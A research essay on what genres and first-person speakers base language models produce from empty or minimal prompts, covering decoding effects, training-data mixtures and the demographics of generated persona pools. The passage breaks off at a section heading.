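Liang and colleagues give a formula for converting the domain shares in a model's output into the shares in its training text, but their derivation contains an error. It treats the probability that a model writes in a domain as the average probability of that domain's texts, when it should be the sum. The formula also doesn't ensure that the shares of all the domains add up to one. These problems did not affect the experiment, because Liang and colleagues lacked the constants that the formula needs. They used the raw output shares as their estimate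 instead, which is correct if the model is calibrated.

Researchers would like to use generated samples to infer the training mixtures of commercial models whose developers keep them secret. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes this approach and another that uses a model's tokenizer instead of generated text. Inferring a secret mixture from samples assumes that the samples match the training text, so the inferred mixture can't be evidence that they do.

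### Why long samples drift away

During training, a model always continues real text, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. A slightly odd word makes the context less like the training data, which makes the next prediction a little worse, so errors can build up.

Researchers test whether a model's samples match real text by measuring entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. If the samples were statistically identical to real text, the entropy along them would equal the model's loss on real text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the two did not stay equal in the language models of the time, because entropy rose steeply as the generated text got longer.

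Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that when base models continue articles and stories, entropy rises about as fast in the largest models as in much smaller ones. They tested models from four families, ranging from about half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a programming solution, and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. For stories and programs, the prompt also included the task. Averaged over 5,000 examples, entropy kept rising as the models generated text, while their loss per token on real text stayed level or fell slightly.

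Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple model of rare events. It assumes that a network's output goes wrong whenever it generates a token that appeared only once in its training data. The chance of this at each step shrinks as the training set grows, at a rate that depends on how quickly token frequencies fall from the most common to the rarest. In code they fall fairly quickly, and ten times as much data roughly halves the risk. Ordinary prose has a much longer tail of rare words, so a larger training set keeps adding words that the network has seen only once. For the short stories, the same tenfold increase would cut the risk by only about a fifth.

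The measured trends roughly matched this. Reducing the error on stories to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data at the rate the theory gives. But code improved noticeably with scale. If that pattern carries over to unprompted output, a large model's code will keep its form for longer than its prose. A classifier applied to the last few hundred tokens of long samples might then overestimate the share of code, because more of the prose had become unrecognisable.

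Entropy is only an indirect guide to voice, because text can become less predictable while the narrator stays the same, and a model can switch from a memoir to an advertisement without a jump in entropy. Cao and colleagues also began every sample with real text, so their results do not show how fast a sample drifts when it starts with no text. The results are still a good reason to estimate each genre's share from the openings of samples.

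### What temperature and truncation do to the shares

Lowering the temperature is a common way to keep long samples coherent, but it also changes which genres appear. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ_y p(y)^(1/T)

Here p(x) is the model's probability for token x, q(x) is the altered probability, and the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while T = 0.5 squares each one, which favours tokens that were already likely.

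Suppose four genres have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and each always opens with a different token. Squaring the shares gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.30. Dividing each square by that sum gives new shares of about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%, so the most common genre's share grows by a third and the rarest genre's falls by two thirds.

Real genres can open in many ways, which can reverse the effect. Suppose the most common genre has 40 equally likely first tokens, each with a probability of 1%. Squaring reduces each probability to 0.0001, for a total of 0.004. The genre's share of samples then falls from 40% at temperature 1 to less than 3%.

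| Genre | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5, one opening token each | Temperature 0.5, if genre A has 40 opening tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53.3% | 2.8% |
| B | 30% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| C | 20% | 13.3% | 27.8% |
| D | 10% | 3.3% | 6.9% |

A low temperature therefore favours genres with predictable openings, which are not necessarily the common ones. In this example the first token determines the genre, so the temperature of later tokens affects only the wording. In practice, a word like "The" can begin a text in almost any genre, so temperature continues to affect which genre is likely until the genre is clear.

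Truncated sampling can eliminate a genre completely. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With one opening token per genre and p set to 0.9, the first three genres add up to exactly 0.9, so the fourth is dropped and the remaining shares become 44%, 33% and 22%. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. If genre A has its 40 openings and k is 3, only the openings of B, C and D are kept, and the most common genre in the training text never appears. In practice k is much larger, but a genre with thousands of possible first words can still be excluded in the same way.

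Cao and colleagues found that as they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.8, entropy fell, which countered the drift, but the loss on real text rose. The altered model gave too little probability to some of what people write. They prove that a method could in principle remove the drift without raising the loss, by adjusting each token's probability according to how unpredictable the text after it would be. They describe the method as impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

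As a compromise, an experimenter studying default voices can sample the opening at temperature 1 and lower the temperature only once the genre is clear. The shares of genres would then come from the unaltered model, although the later wording would still be more conventional than in real text.

### Why the likeliest text is often boilerplate

Some experimenters use greedy decoding (temperature zero), which always takes the most likely token, to find a model's default output. This output may not belong to the most common genre in the training text, because the single most probable text can easily belong to a rare genre.

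Take a corpus in which 60% of documents are web articles and 1% are licence notices. The articles vary enormously, and even their most popular opening sentence occurs in only one article in 100,000. Licence notices are nearly all copies of a few standard forms, and the most popular opening occurs in one notice in 100. The probability that a document begins with each is:

- most popular article opening: 0.60 × 0.00001 = 0.000006
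- most popular licence opening: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The licence opening is about 17 times as likely as the article opening, although articles are 60 times as common as licences. Licences concentrate their probability on a few wordings, whereas articles spread theirs over millions of different texts, so a given article opening tends to be less likely.

Greedy decoding only approximates the search for the most probable text, because it commits to one token at a time. Suppose that 60% of the training documents are articles, a tenth of which open with "The", and that about 1% are copies of a licence that opens with "Copyright". "The" then has a probability of at least 6% and "Copyright" about 1%, so greedy decoding starts with "The" and can never reach the licence. It may still produce other boilerplate, since it picks the most conventional continuation at every later step. Beam search, which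 extends several candidate texts in parallel, has a better chance of finding the licence. The two methods both aim at the most probable text but can produce different genres, and neither estimates how common the genres are.

### Empty outputs and loops

The likeliest output of a model can be one that it almost never produces. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that this can happen even if the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. ("MAP" stands for maximum a posteriori, the statisticians' name for picking the most probable answer.)

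In one example, a scientific paper could have any of 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, so each has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. A faulty dataset sometimes replaces the abstract with one of ten bad strings. A bad string becomes the most probable output once the error rate passes about 8 in 10³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were faulty, a perfect model would assign each bad string a higher probability than any good abstract, yet sampling from the model would produce a bad string only about once in a trillion tries.

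Sampling reproduces scattered errors that a search for the most probable text would remove. In another example from the paper, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is an arithmetical error.) The most probable story has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. However, a search can easily return one of a few repeated strings, which sampling is less likely to do.

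The empty string is the most extreme case of a repeated output. A model produces it whenever it chooses the end token first, so the whole probability of that choice goes to a single string. At a loss of 2.5 nats per token, a typical ten-token text has a probability of about 1 in 70 billion. An empty output with a probability of one in a billion would be about 70 times as likely, and typical longer texts are much less likely still.

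Yoshida and colleagues used an exact search to find the most probable responses of LLaMA-7B, a base model, to 1,000 instructions in a question-and-response format. The search is feasible because it can discard any partial text that is already less likely than the best complete one found so far. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. For two post-trained versions of the model, the figures were 16% and 7.7%, as one would expect after training on examples that always contained a full response.

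LLaMA-7B's most probable response was usually empty when the instruction allowed many good answers. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. The probability of an empty response tended to fall or stay level as the expected answer got longer, but longer answers had more possible wordings, so each one was less likely. An unprompted model can write almost anything, so by the same reasoning its most probable output should very often be empty or boilerplate.

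Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable outputs of a translation model and a small story-writing model, and many were empty. When they required an exact length, of up to 12 tokens, the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent, provided the length left room for a complete sentence. We can therefore infer very little from an empty result about the voices a model can produce.

Repetition is the other well-known failure. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that GPT-2 produced degenerate text under beam search. Such text often repeats the same phrase. Holtzman and colleagues also introduced top-p sampling, which avoids the very unlikely tokens that derail a text but doesn't always choose the most likely one.

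Repetition in the context makes more repetition likely, so the length of a loop depends heavily on the decoding method. If the chance of another repeat is 90% once a phrase has appeared several times, ancestral sampling will leave the loop after about ten rounds on average, while greedy decoding will never leave it because repeating is always the most likely option. Price lists and tables are more prone to loops than memoirs because real lists contain repetition.

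Discarding samples that fall into loops can also bias a count of genres, even if every token was drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities. Suppose that 60 of 100 samples are prose and 40 are lists, and that half of the lists but none of the prose samples loop. If an experimenter discards the looping samples as failures, 60 prose samples and 20 lists remain, so the share of lists falls from 40% to 25%.

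## Which kinds of document base models write from nothing

Given an empty prompt, GPT-2 often wrote news, while several newer base models begin with a math problem or a programming question. Changes in the training text probably explain much of the difference. The evidence is patchy because most of it comes from single outputs or from studies done for other purposes.

### GPT-2 and the text it memorised

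OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 texts with the largest GPT-2 model to find out how much of its training data it would reproduce.

Carlini and colleagues used three methods, generating 200,000 texts of 256 tokens with each. The first gave the model only a start token and sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at every step. The second also gave it only a start token, but began at a temperature of 10, which made the opening almost random, and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens. The third gave the model a snippet of 5 to 10 tokens from a web page. They then ranked the texts by six measures meant to pick out memorised passages and checked 1,800 high-ranking ones by hand. Of these, 604 contained text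 from the training data. The table gives the main categories, and one text can belong to several.

| Category | Start token, top 40 (191 texts) | Start token, high temperature (140) | Web snippet (273) | Reported total (604) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and international news | 88 | 31 | 7 | 109 |
| Forum or wiki entries | 34 | 17 | 9 | 53 |
| Licences, terms of use, copyright notices | 28 | 24 | 36 | 54 |
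| Contact details | 20 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Promotional text | 18 | 20 | 14 | 45 |
| Lists of named items | 15 | 12 | 53 | 54 |
| Religious texts | under 5 | 28 | under 5 | 25 |
| Log files and error reports | under 5 | under 5 | 86 | 79 |
| Configuration files | under 5 | under 5 | 32 | 30 |
| Code | under 5 | under 5 | 29 | 31 |

The figures are rough. The paper reports 79 log files in total but 86 for the web snippets alone, and several other rows have the same problem.

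Still, the differences between methods are too large to be counting errors. Log files are the second-largest category overall, yet almost none came from an empty prompt. GPT-2 mostly wrote them after a few tokens that may already have looked like a log, so the totals are not evidence that it writes error logs by default. The two empty-prompt methods also gave different results. With a nearly random opening, news fell from 46% of the memorised texts to 22%, and religious text rose from almost nothing to 20%.

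These are counts of memorised text, which is a poor guide to what GPT-2 usually writes. The model reproduced the whole MIT software licence, which appears thousands of times in its training data. Several hundred of the first 200,000 samples, less than half a percent, were copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. Many of the news texts were lists of headlines from the website The Hill, in a fixed layout separated by vertical bars. A model can memorise such a layout much more easily than an ordinary news story.

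OpenAI published data that give a much better basis for a count. For each of the four sizes of GPT-2, it released 250,000 samples generated at temperature 1 without truncation and another 250,000 with each token drawn from the 40 most likely. It also released 250,000 real WebText documents. Sorting all three sets with the same classifier could show how the model's mix of genres differs from WebText's and how truncation changes it.

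The release has no genre labels because OpenAI meant it for research on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's own detectors had accuracies in the mid-90s percent on the truncated samples, but only in the mid-70s to high 80s on the untruncated ones. Truncation evidently makes text less like real documents in some way, but detection accuracy doesn't show whether the difference involves genre.

### The likeliest outputs of open models in 2024

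In May 2024 a researcher surveyed what a range of open models wrote when given only a start token. The survey recorded each model's single most likely output rather than a sample of outputs. The most likely text tends to be formulaic, even when the formula is rare in the training data. Three of the models had been post-trained, including Phi-3, whose weights Microsoft released only in post-trained versions.

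| Model | Post-trained? | Likeliest output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | no | an arithmetic exercise with three answer choices |
| Llama 2 | no | a tagged programming question about reading a checkbox on a web page |
| OLMo 1.7 | no | a programming question about sharing a variable between two files |
| Mistral | no | a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma |
| JetMoE | no | the opening lines of a program in C |
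| Gemma | no | the start token, repeated endlessly |
| Phi-3 | yes | a question about a text-editing command, with a reply |
| Mistral Instruct | yes | an arithmetic exercise |
| OpenHermes (built on Mistral) | yes | a guide to making a birdhouse |

The researcher took the question-and-answer openings as a sign of mid-training. Llama 3's exercise defines three numbers by simple sums, asks which choice is closest to the last one, and gives the right answer, "b". It reads as if a program had filled in the numbers. Ordinary web pages contain very little text like this, so Llama 3's developers probably added it on purpose. OLMo 1.7 also fits the pattern, since its developers say the late phase of its training included Flan, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers.

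The researcher also pointed out counterexamples in the survey. JetMoE's developers describe a similar late phase, but the model wrote C code. OpenHermes learned from a large set of instructions, code and mathematics and still wrote about a birdhouse. The researcher suspected that Mistral's developers had used instruction data too, because the model performed so well for its time, but the Tulsa list shows no sign of it. A model may therefore have had plenty of question-and-answer data even if it doesn't open with a question.

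A programming question also doesn't prove that a model had any mid-training. Mansour and Heckel list Stack Exchange among the sources of the first Llama model's pretraining data. If Llama 2's developers used it again, the model could have learned its checkbox question there. Such questions often begin with stock phrases like "How to get the value of", so one could plausibly be the model's most likely output.

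Llama 3's arithmetic is stronger evidence, but only that its training text contained many exercises built on the same template. Those exercises could have made up a small fraction of a percent of the text. Ordinary sampling does somewhat support the inference in this case, because the Llama3-8B samples in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* also leaned towards code and questions.

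Gemma's output gives no information about genre. The researcher suggested that the downloaded copy was faulty or that long runs of start tokens had accidentally got into the training data.

### What the web contains

Most training text comes from the web, where questions with answers are rare. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, already cleared of junk and duplicates, into 24 topics and 24 formats. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels then labelled the whole corpus.

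They also measured how these shares change under two popular quality filters, which developers use to keep only the part of a web crawl that seems most useful for training. The table shows the shares for half of the formats, as percentages of the text.

| Format | Cleaned web text | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
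| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Legal notices | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Personal blogs are by far the largest format in the corpus, but none of the six base models in the 2024 survey opened with one. Three opened with a question. Mistral's Tulsa list was the closest match to ordinary web text, and lists of that kind make up 3.1% of the corpus.

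Legal notices show how much memorisation can distort a count. They make up 0.6% of the web text, but licences and similar notices made up 15% of the memorised texts that GPT-2 produced by the first method. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked from Reddit, which had a different mix of documents, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Entertainment is the largest topic at 8.1%, followed by politics at 7.9% and business at 7.5%. Science and technology, which includes mathematics, makes up only 4.1%. Web corpora also tend to contain little code, partly because some cleaning procedures discard any page with curly brackets. Developers add code from sites such as GitHub, so JetMoE's C program probably came from a deliberately added source.

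The small shares are less certain than the large ones. On pages where the large model labeled the format with high confidence, the small classifier matched its label about 92% of the time overall and about 80% of the time in the worst category. Errors at that rate could noticeably change the measured share of a category whose true share is 1%.

### From selling to explaining

The FineWeb-Edu filter keeps pages that score high for educational value. The scores come from a small model trained to predict Llama-3-70B's ratings of a set of pages. A shop's description of a tent would score low, and an explanation of how tent fabric keeps out rain would score much higher. Filtering reduces the combined share of product pages and advertisements from 13.7% of the text to 4.6%, and raises that of knowledge articles, tutorials and academic writing from 9.9% to 31.6%.

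The DCLM filter cuts product pages even further. It keeps pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, along with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Comment sections grow by half, and creative writing and question-and-answer forums roughly triple. A model trained on this text should sound less like a product page and less like a textbook than one trained on FineWeb-Edu.

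Mansour and Heckel reached similar conclusions with a different method. They had GPT-4o-mini sort random texts from seven web datasets into 13 themes. The four datasets that had been through a learned quality filter contained much less advertising than the other three.

The published unprompted samples fit this pattern. Falcon-7B, whose training data had no such filter, wrote the estate agent's listing and an introduction to showing 3D models on web pages. FineWeb-Edu-1.8B wrote its article on blood vessels and a report of a university experiment on magnetic fields and DNA. DCLM-7B wrote the student's post and a chemistry lesson with instructions to wash aluminium chloride off the hands under a tap. Two published examples per model are too few to measure the shift.

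A filter also changes the writing within each format. Wettig and colleagues trained three models of about a billion parameters and measured each one's perplexity on ordinary web text. It was 12.1 for the model trained on unfiltered text and 14.7 for the one trained on text that passed the FineWeb-Edu filter. The third model's training text had the same topic and format shares as the filtered text, but its pages were picked at random within each category. That model's perplexity was 12.9.

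The change in shares therefore accounts for less than a third of the increase. The rest must come from which pages the filter picks within each category. The blog posts it keeps are presumably more like lessons than typical blog posts are, in which case counting formats would miss part of the change in register.

Choosing training data to raise benchmark scores also favors explanatory writing. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of document formats that would produce the best scores on two standard tests, one of exam knowledge and one of everyday common sense. Tutorials and academic writing made up 37% of the resulting mixture, compared with 6% of the original corpus, and the mixture contained no advertisements. A base model trained on it would probably explain things by default, even if its developer hadn't set out to change its voice.

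### Mid-training and the default genre

Mid-training adds question-and-answer text much more directly. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the open OLMo 2 models, describes mid-training mixes of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. Mathematics made up 20.8% of the smallest mix and 10.8% of the largest, even though the developers repeated that data four times in the largest. The mixes also included data from Flan and Stack Exchange. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers reformatted the Stack Exchange pages as questions with answers and kept only those with an accepted answer and enough votes.

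*Olmo 3* (2025) breaks down the 100 billion tokens of mid-training data used for the next generation. Flan makes up 5.0%, and a set of example conversations for assistants makes up another 1.1%. Nine collections of written-out reasoning, much of it generated by other models, add 8.3%.

These shares understate how often a document of this kind begins. Olmo 3's mix contains 14.8 million Flan documents averaging about 340 tokens. If the other documents average 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, there are 95 million of them, and Flan supplies more than 13% of all document openings. When an empty prompt marks the start of a document, the model has to predict a document opening.

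On the other hand, Flan's 5 billion tokens are less than 0.1% of Olmo 3's training data, because the main phase of pretraining had nearly 6 trillion. Flan would hardly appear in the model's default genres if they followed its whole training history, but would be common if they followed the most recent data. The calibration argument suggests they follow the recent data, since a model in mid-training lowers its loss by matching the mid-training mix. But mid-training is short, and nobody seems to have measured how far it moves the defaults.

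In an online notebook, *olmo3 7b base*, a programmer gave a word problem about boxes of cupcakes to two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one from late in the main phase of pretraining and one from mid-training. The earlier version did not solve the problem. It added a remark that using algebra would be fine, then continued with questions 8 to 11 of a school worksheet, including one about whether it is better to be a good listener or a good talker. The mid-trained version wrote "Answer:", correctly worked out that there were four boxes, and then wrote a second problem about counting squares in a grid.

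Both are reasonable continuations of an exercise, but the first is a sheet for pupils to fill in and the second is a set of worked solutions, as one would expect if mid-training had taught the model that answers follow questions. However, the comparison rests on one sample from each version, and the prompt was a complete mathematics problem, not an empty prompt.

The notebook also has samples from a vaguer prompt, "Base Large Language Model is", one from the early version and one from the finished base model. The early version produced a guide to installing Llama 2 on Windows, and the finished one produced a news report about an invented model called ALM. Both continuations began with a number ("13 billion parameters" and "34% better"), probably because the prompt ended with a stray space. The tokenizer normally joins a space to the word after it but keeps it separate from a number, so a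 lone space is a sign that a number comes next. The stray space may have pushed both samples towards technology news.

### The missing count for current models

The largest survey of nearly unprompted text covers only post-trained models. Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 samples from sixteen models in four families and had one of the sixteen, GPT-OSS-120B, label them by topic. Mathematics and programming were among the five most common topics in every family. Together they made up 51.7% of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, and about a fifth of the output of Qwen and DeepSeek. Llama wrote the least text on technical subjects, and its most common topic was literature, at 9.1%.

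Kwon and Zou classed 4.6% of DeepSeek's samples as religion, compared with 2.6% of Qwen's, 1.9% of Llama's and almost none of GPT-OSS's. DeepSeek's share looks about normal for the web, since religion is 4.8% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted. The other three families write unusually little about religion by that measure, although Kwon and Zou single out DeepSeek for writing a lot about it. The comparison is loose because the two studies define their categories differently.

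Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that its training included a lot of exam material. Their samples can't show whether this material came in pretraining, mid-training or post-training. Two versions of Qwen3-235B, one post-trained to answer directly and the other to reason at length, had topic distributions with a similarity of 0.93 out of 1. They may have inherited these topics from their shared base model, which would suggest that the exam material came before post-training, but their developers could also have used some of the same data to post-train both.

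No one appears to have systematically counted the genres produced by the base models of 2025 and 2026, including Olmo 3, the base versions of Qwen3, and Apertus, a Swiss model with open training data. The nearest equivalent is the 100,000 samples that Liang and colleagues sorted by domain, but those came from MAP-Neo, a 2024 model.

Olmo 3 would suit such a count because its developers have released its training data and versions of the model from before and after mid-training. An experimenter could draw 10,000 samples from each version at temperature 1, starting from a document boundary. With that many samples, chance would shift the estimate for a genre with a 5% share by only about 0.2 percentage points. Wettig and colleagues offer a version of their classifier that doesn't need a web address, so it could sort generated text, but the experimenter would have to add source code and exam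 exercises to its 24 formats. If exam exercises were rare before mid-training and common afterwards, that would be strong evidence that mid-training had changed the default genre. If they were already common before it, the explanation would have to lie in the main pretraining data.

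## Who speaks when a base model writes in the first person

Much of what base models write has no evident speaker, so researchers who want one have to prompt for it. They give the model a question about somebody's life, or the start of a sentence such as "My job is to", without saying who the person is. The published samples feature fairly ordinary people, such as a library manager and an unemployed man in Tennessee. On average, the speakers are younger and better educated than the American public. Their other traits depend heavily on the prompt and on how researchers label the stories.

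### Life stories from a single prompt

Moon and colleagues generated most of their life stories, a collection they call Anthology, with davinci-002, which they chose as the largest base model available at the time. They prompted it with "Tell me about yourself", followed by questions about the person's age, where they grew up, which events had shaped them, what mattered to them and what they enjoyed. Unsurprisingly, several of the published stories give an age in the first line or two.

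One narrator is 23, came to New York from the Dominican Republic as a small child, plays the guitar and likes to sit alone at the back of the cinema. Another is 29, left law enforcement for a job in a Texas library and now manages three branches. A third is a 30-year-old man from Clarksville, Tennessee, who was homeschooled, has never had a job and writes, "I still have no friends and I still don't talk to anybody."

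The longest published story begins as a memoir about a stepfamily and turns into a sermon on why God allows suffering. The details are not very consistent. The stepmother is "an awesome woman" in the first sentence, but later the narrator uses her as the standard for bad parenting. The text stays in the first person throughout, so a first-person speaker can persist even when the genre and register change.

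These few examples can't represent 10,000 stories, and the pool is not a raw sample, because Moon and colleagues inspected the stories by hand and removed text that had gone off course. They also advise tuning top-k and top-p, the settings for truncated sampling, to keep stories varied but consistent. If they did this for Anthology, they may not have drawn from the model's full probabilities, even at temperature 1.

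### Interviews, and the text the filter removed

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, used a whole interview instead of a single prompt. They took open-ended questions from the American Voices Project, an oral-history study, and had a base model answer each one with the earlier questions and answers in context. Using Mistral-Small, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 1, they collected about 40,000 transcripts averaging 2,500 tokens.

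The models often failed to keep the speaker consistent over that length. A narrator who grew up in California might later claim to have always lived in another state. The models also interrupted answers with sound-recording credits, web-page code or the interviewer's next question. Kang and colleagues had a post-trained model check every answer and reject any that contradicted earlier ones or contained code, comments from other people or a swap of roles. After a rejection, the base model tried again.

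This filter makes sense for simulating survey respondents, but it removes some of the evidence about default voices. A sound credit after an interview answer is a reasonable continuation of a podcast page, which contains more than the guest's answers. The model's output may reflect that kind of page as strongly as it reflects the person talking. The filtered pool therefore shows who speaks when one person keeps talking. The rejection rate would be a useful measure of how often the model keeps one person talking on its own.

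Some evidence suggests that the surviving speakers have personas in the strict sense, with attitudes that carry over into later text. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) reports a test based on a survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as honesty and intelligence. The test measured how much more favourably a party's supporters rated it than its opponents did. In one of the two comparisons, this gap was 1.63 points for real people. For Mistral-Small, it was 0.05 when the context held a list of demographic answers, including a party, and 1.02 when the context held an interview transcript.

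Still, the researchers had selected these speakers for consistency and matched them to real partisans. The result shows that a long first-person text can keep a base model writing as the same speaker, but not how consistently the model would maintain a speaker it produced without any of this help.

### Estimating a narrator's age, gender and income

A life story often leaves out details that a survey researcher needs. To estimate them, Moon and colleagues first used GPT-4o to search the story for explicit statements of age, household income and education. When it found none, they put a multiple-choice question after the story and had Llama 3 answer it 40 times at temperature 1. If 30 of the 40 answers were "Female", for example, they would record the narrator as 75% likely to be a woman.

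They always used the second step for race, gender and party, even when the story stated them. The man from Clarksville calls himself white and male, but his race and gender labels would still have come from Llama 3's answers.

With 40 answers per story, chance can shift a probability near 50% by about eight percentage points. These errors largely cancel out over 10,000 stories, but any bias in Llama 3's answers does not. For example, if a story describes a fishing trip and gives no hint of the narrator's gender, Llama 3's answers reflect the gender it associates with such stories. The demographic figures for the pool therefore combine the speakers that davinci-002 produced with Llama 3's bias, and more answers per story would not separate the two.

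### Who the speakers are

Kang's dissertation compares both pools with the 2021 US Census. The percentages below describe the pools before any matching to a survey. The single-prompt pool is Anthology, and the interview pool is the later collection of about 40,000 transcripts.

| Trait | US Census | Single-prompt pool | Interview pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 17.8 | 42.5 | 31.9 |
| Aged 30–49 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 37.1 |
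| Aged 50–64 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Aged 65 or over | 22.7 | 7.7 | 17.8 |
| Male | 49.0 | 52.2 | 50.4 |
| Female | 51.0 | 29.3 | 49.6 |
| High school | 37.9 | 14.8 | 21.9 |
| Some college, no degree | 27.1 | 26.5 | 24.9 |
| Bachelor's degree | 22.2 | 32.0 | 34.5 |
| Postgraduate | 12.8 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| Income under $50,000 | 36.1 | 50.8 | 34.3 |
| Income $50,000–100,000 | 28.1 | 24.8 | 22.7 |
| Income over $100,000 | 35.8 | 24.4 | 43.0 |
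| White | 63.7 | 40.8 | 46.6 |
| Black | 11.4 | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| Hispanic | 15.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Asian | 5.2 | 8.2 | 16.2 |
| Other race | 3.8 | 32.0 | 12.9 |

The clearest patterns are that the speakers are disproportionately young and well educated. In both pools, people under 30 are much more common than in the Census, and people aged 50 to 64 are only about half as common. More than half of the speakers in each pool have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of the public. The age pattern in the single-prompt pool is probably real, because the prompt called for an age and GPT-4o could usually find one in the text. The pattern may reflect who writes about themselves online, but these figures can't confirm that.

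Gender and income are much less stable, and neither has a single default that carries over from one set-up to the next. Women make up 29% of one pool and 50% of the other, while the share of speakers with incomes over $100,000 rises from 24% to 43%. The pools differ in base model, prompt, length and filtering, so we can't tell which difference caused these shifts.

Some of the oddities may come from the labelling. In the single-prompt pool, 18.5% of speakers are neither male nor female, presumably because Llama 3 chose "Other" or "Prefer not to answer". The order of the options may also matter. The first options printed for the questions are ages 18–29, male, an income below $10,000, and American Indian or Alaska Native. All four belong to groups overrepresented in this pool, if Kang's table counts the last one under "Other race".

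A labelling model biased towards the first option would produce much of this pattern, but would not explain the education figures, where the first option is "Less than high school". Moon and colleagues reversed or shuffled the options in their opinion questions to reduce this kind of bias. If they kept the answer options for the demographic questions in the printed order, the figures for race and gender deserve little trust.

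*Anamnesis* gives another reason for caution. Its public pool has 34,907 of the interview-style stories, each labelled with inferred probabilities instead of a fixed identity. Nine of the ten income brackets below $100,000, all except $20,000 to $29,999, together hold 32.1% of the total probability. In Kang's table, 57% of the interview pool is below $100,000. If the two sets of labels are comparable, about a quarter of all the speakers fall into the $20,000 to $29,999 bracket. This looks more like an artifact of the labelling model than a fact about the stories. *Anamnesis* warns that its labels may contain errors and stereotypes.

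Moon and colleagues asked their narrators about political party, but Kang's table has no breakdown by party, so we can't tell from it whether these speakers lean towards the Democrats or the Republicans before matching.

### Why the pool needed matching

The single-prompt pool would make a poor sample of Americans. If age and gender are independent, women aged 65 or over make up about 2.3% of it, or about 230 of its 10,000 stories. A survey of 2,537 people that mirrored the Census would need about 290 such women, so the pool would have too few even though it is four times the size of the survey.

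Moon and colleagues therefore chose stories to match real respondents in surveys by the Pew Research Center. They scored each pairing of a person and a story as

w(h, v) = P(d₁ = t₁) × P(d₂ = t₂) × … × P(d_k = t_k)

Here h is the person, v is the narrator of the story, and t₁ to t_k are the person's traits. Each factor is the estimated probability that the narrator shares one of those traits. Suppose the person is a woman in her forties with a bachelor's degree. If the narrator has a 90% chance of being aged 30 to 49, a 60% chance of being female and a 50% chance of having a bachelor's degree, the score is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27.

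In one version of the method, every person gets a different story, and an algorithm maximises the total score. In the other, called greedy matching, each person gets the highest-scoring story even if somebody else already has it. Greedy matching works around the shortage of older women among the narrators because one narrator can stand in for several people. In both versions, the researchers add the real person's traits to the end of the story, then ask the survey questions.

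They tested the method on a survey about food and biomedical issues, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into another. For Llama 3 70B, the distance from the human answers was 0.270 with randomly assigned stories and 0.227 with greedy matching. Two random halves of the human respondents were only 0.057 apart. Even when they assigned stories at random, they added the real person's traits, so a story by a 23-year-old from Queens could end with the statement that the writer was over 65. The comparison shows that such contradictions make the model's answers match the human ones less closely, but it doesn't measure how the model would answer with the stories alone.

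Matching did not remove the lean towards youth. The distance was 0.200 for respondents aged 18 to 49 and 0.303 for those aged 65 or over. A shortage of older narrators may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was similar (0.229 and 0.329) when the researchers gave the model a list of traits and no story.

### Finishing "My job is to"

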